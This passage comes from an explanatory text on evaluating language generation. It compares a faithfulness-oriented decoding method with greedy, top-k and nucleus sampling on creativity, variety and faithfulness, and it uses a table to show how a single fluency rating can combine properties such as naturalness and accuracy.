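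A second step favours tokens that are close in meaning to words in the passage or that the model associates with them. In one example, this step corrected the number of seasons Michael Jordan played from 14, which came from the model's memory, to the 15 given in the passage. Without this step, the share of faithful replies fell from 90.8% to 85.5%. Duong and colleagues had deliberately introduced errors by using a model that had no access to the table, so it makes sense that this kind of mixing needs a safeguard.

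The method removed only part of the trade-off. Its replies were more varied than greedy decoding's and slightly more faithful than context-aware decoding's, but no more creative than greedy decoding's. On five other models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it always scored lower on creativity than top-k sampling, and it beat greedy decoding on creativity only on the two largest Qwen models, by 0.3 points each.

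Five annotators who compared replies to 200 conversations viewed the method more favourably. They preferred it to greedy decoding 1.25 times as often as the reverse for creativity, and 1.5 times as often for naturalness. They also preferred it to nucleus sampling 1.9 times as often for naturalness, although nucleus sampling had the same variety score and a higher creativity score. Replies that copied less therefore didn't necessarily sound more natural.

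### What fluency ratings measure

Neither the workers in the restaurant competition nor Mahlaza and colleagues' participants could see how often a system repeated itself. The table separates properties that a single fluency score can combine.

| Property | What a rater needs to see | How a template might do |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | A sentence | Well, unless a value doesn't fit, as in "a Architect" |
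| Naturalness | A whole text, and the conversation if there is one | Well in a short description, but poorly in a conversation it ignores |
| Variety | Many texts from the same system | Poorly if the same few sentences keep recurring |
| Usefulness | The reader's question or task | Well if it includes the facts the reader needs |
| Faithfulness | The record | Well if the right values are in the right slots and the fixed wording suits them |

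Naturalness and quality can vary independently. One system in the restaurant competition ranked first for naturalness but shared last place for quality. Mahlaza and colleagues found correlations of 0.45 to 0.51 between their quality and naturalness ratings, which means that one rating accounts for only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the other.

Researchers need to check accuracy separately, against the record or another reliable source, because readers can approve of a text without noticing its errors or despite noticing them. They could test usefulness differently, by asking people to choose a restaurant for under £20 from several descriptions and counting how often they choose correctly. A plain template that always gives the price might do better on this test than a more natural text that leaves it out.
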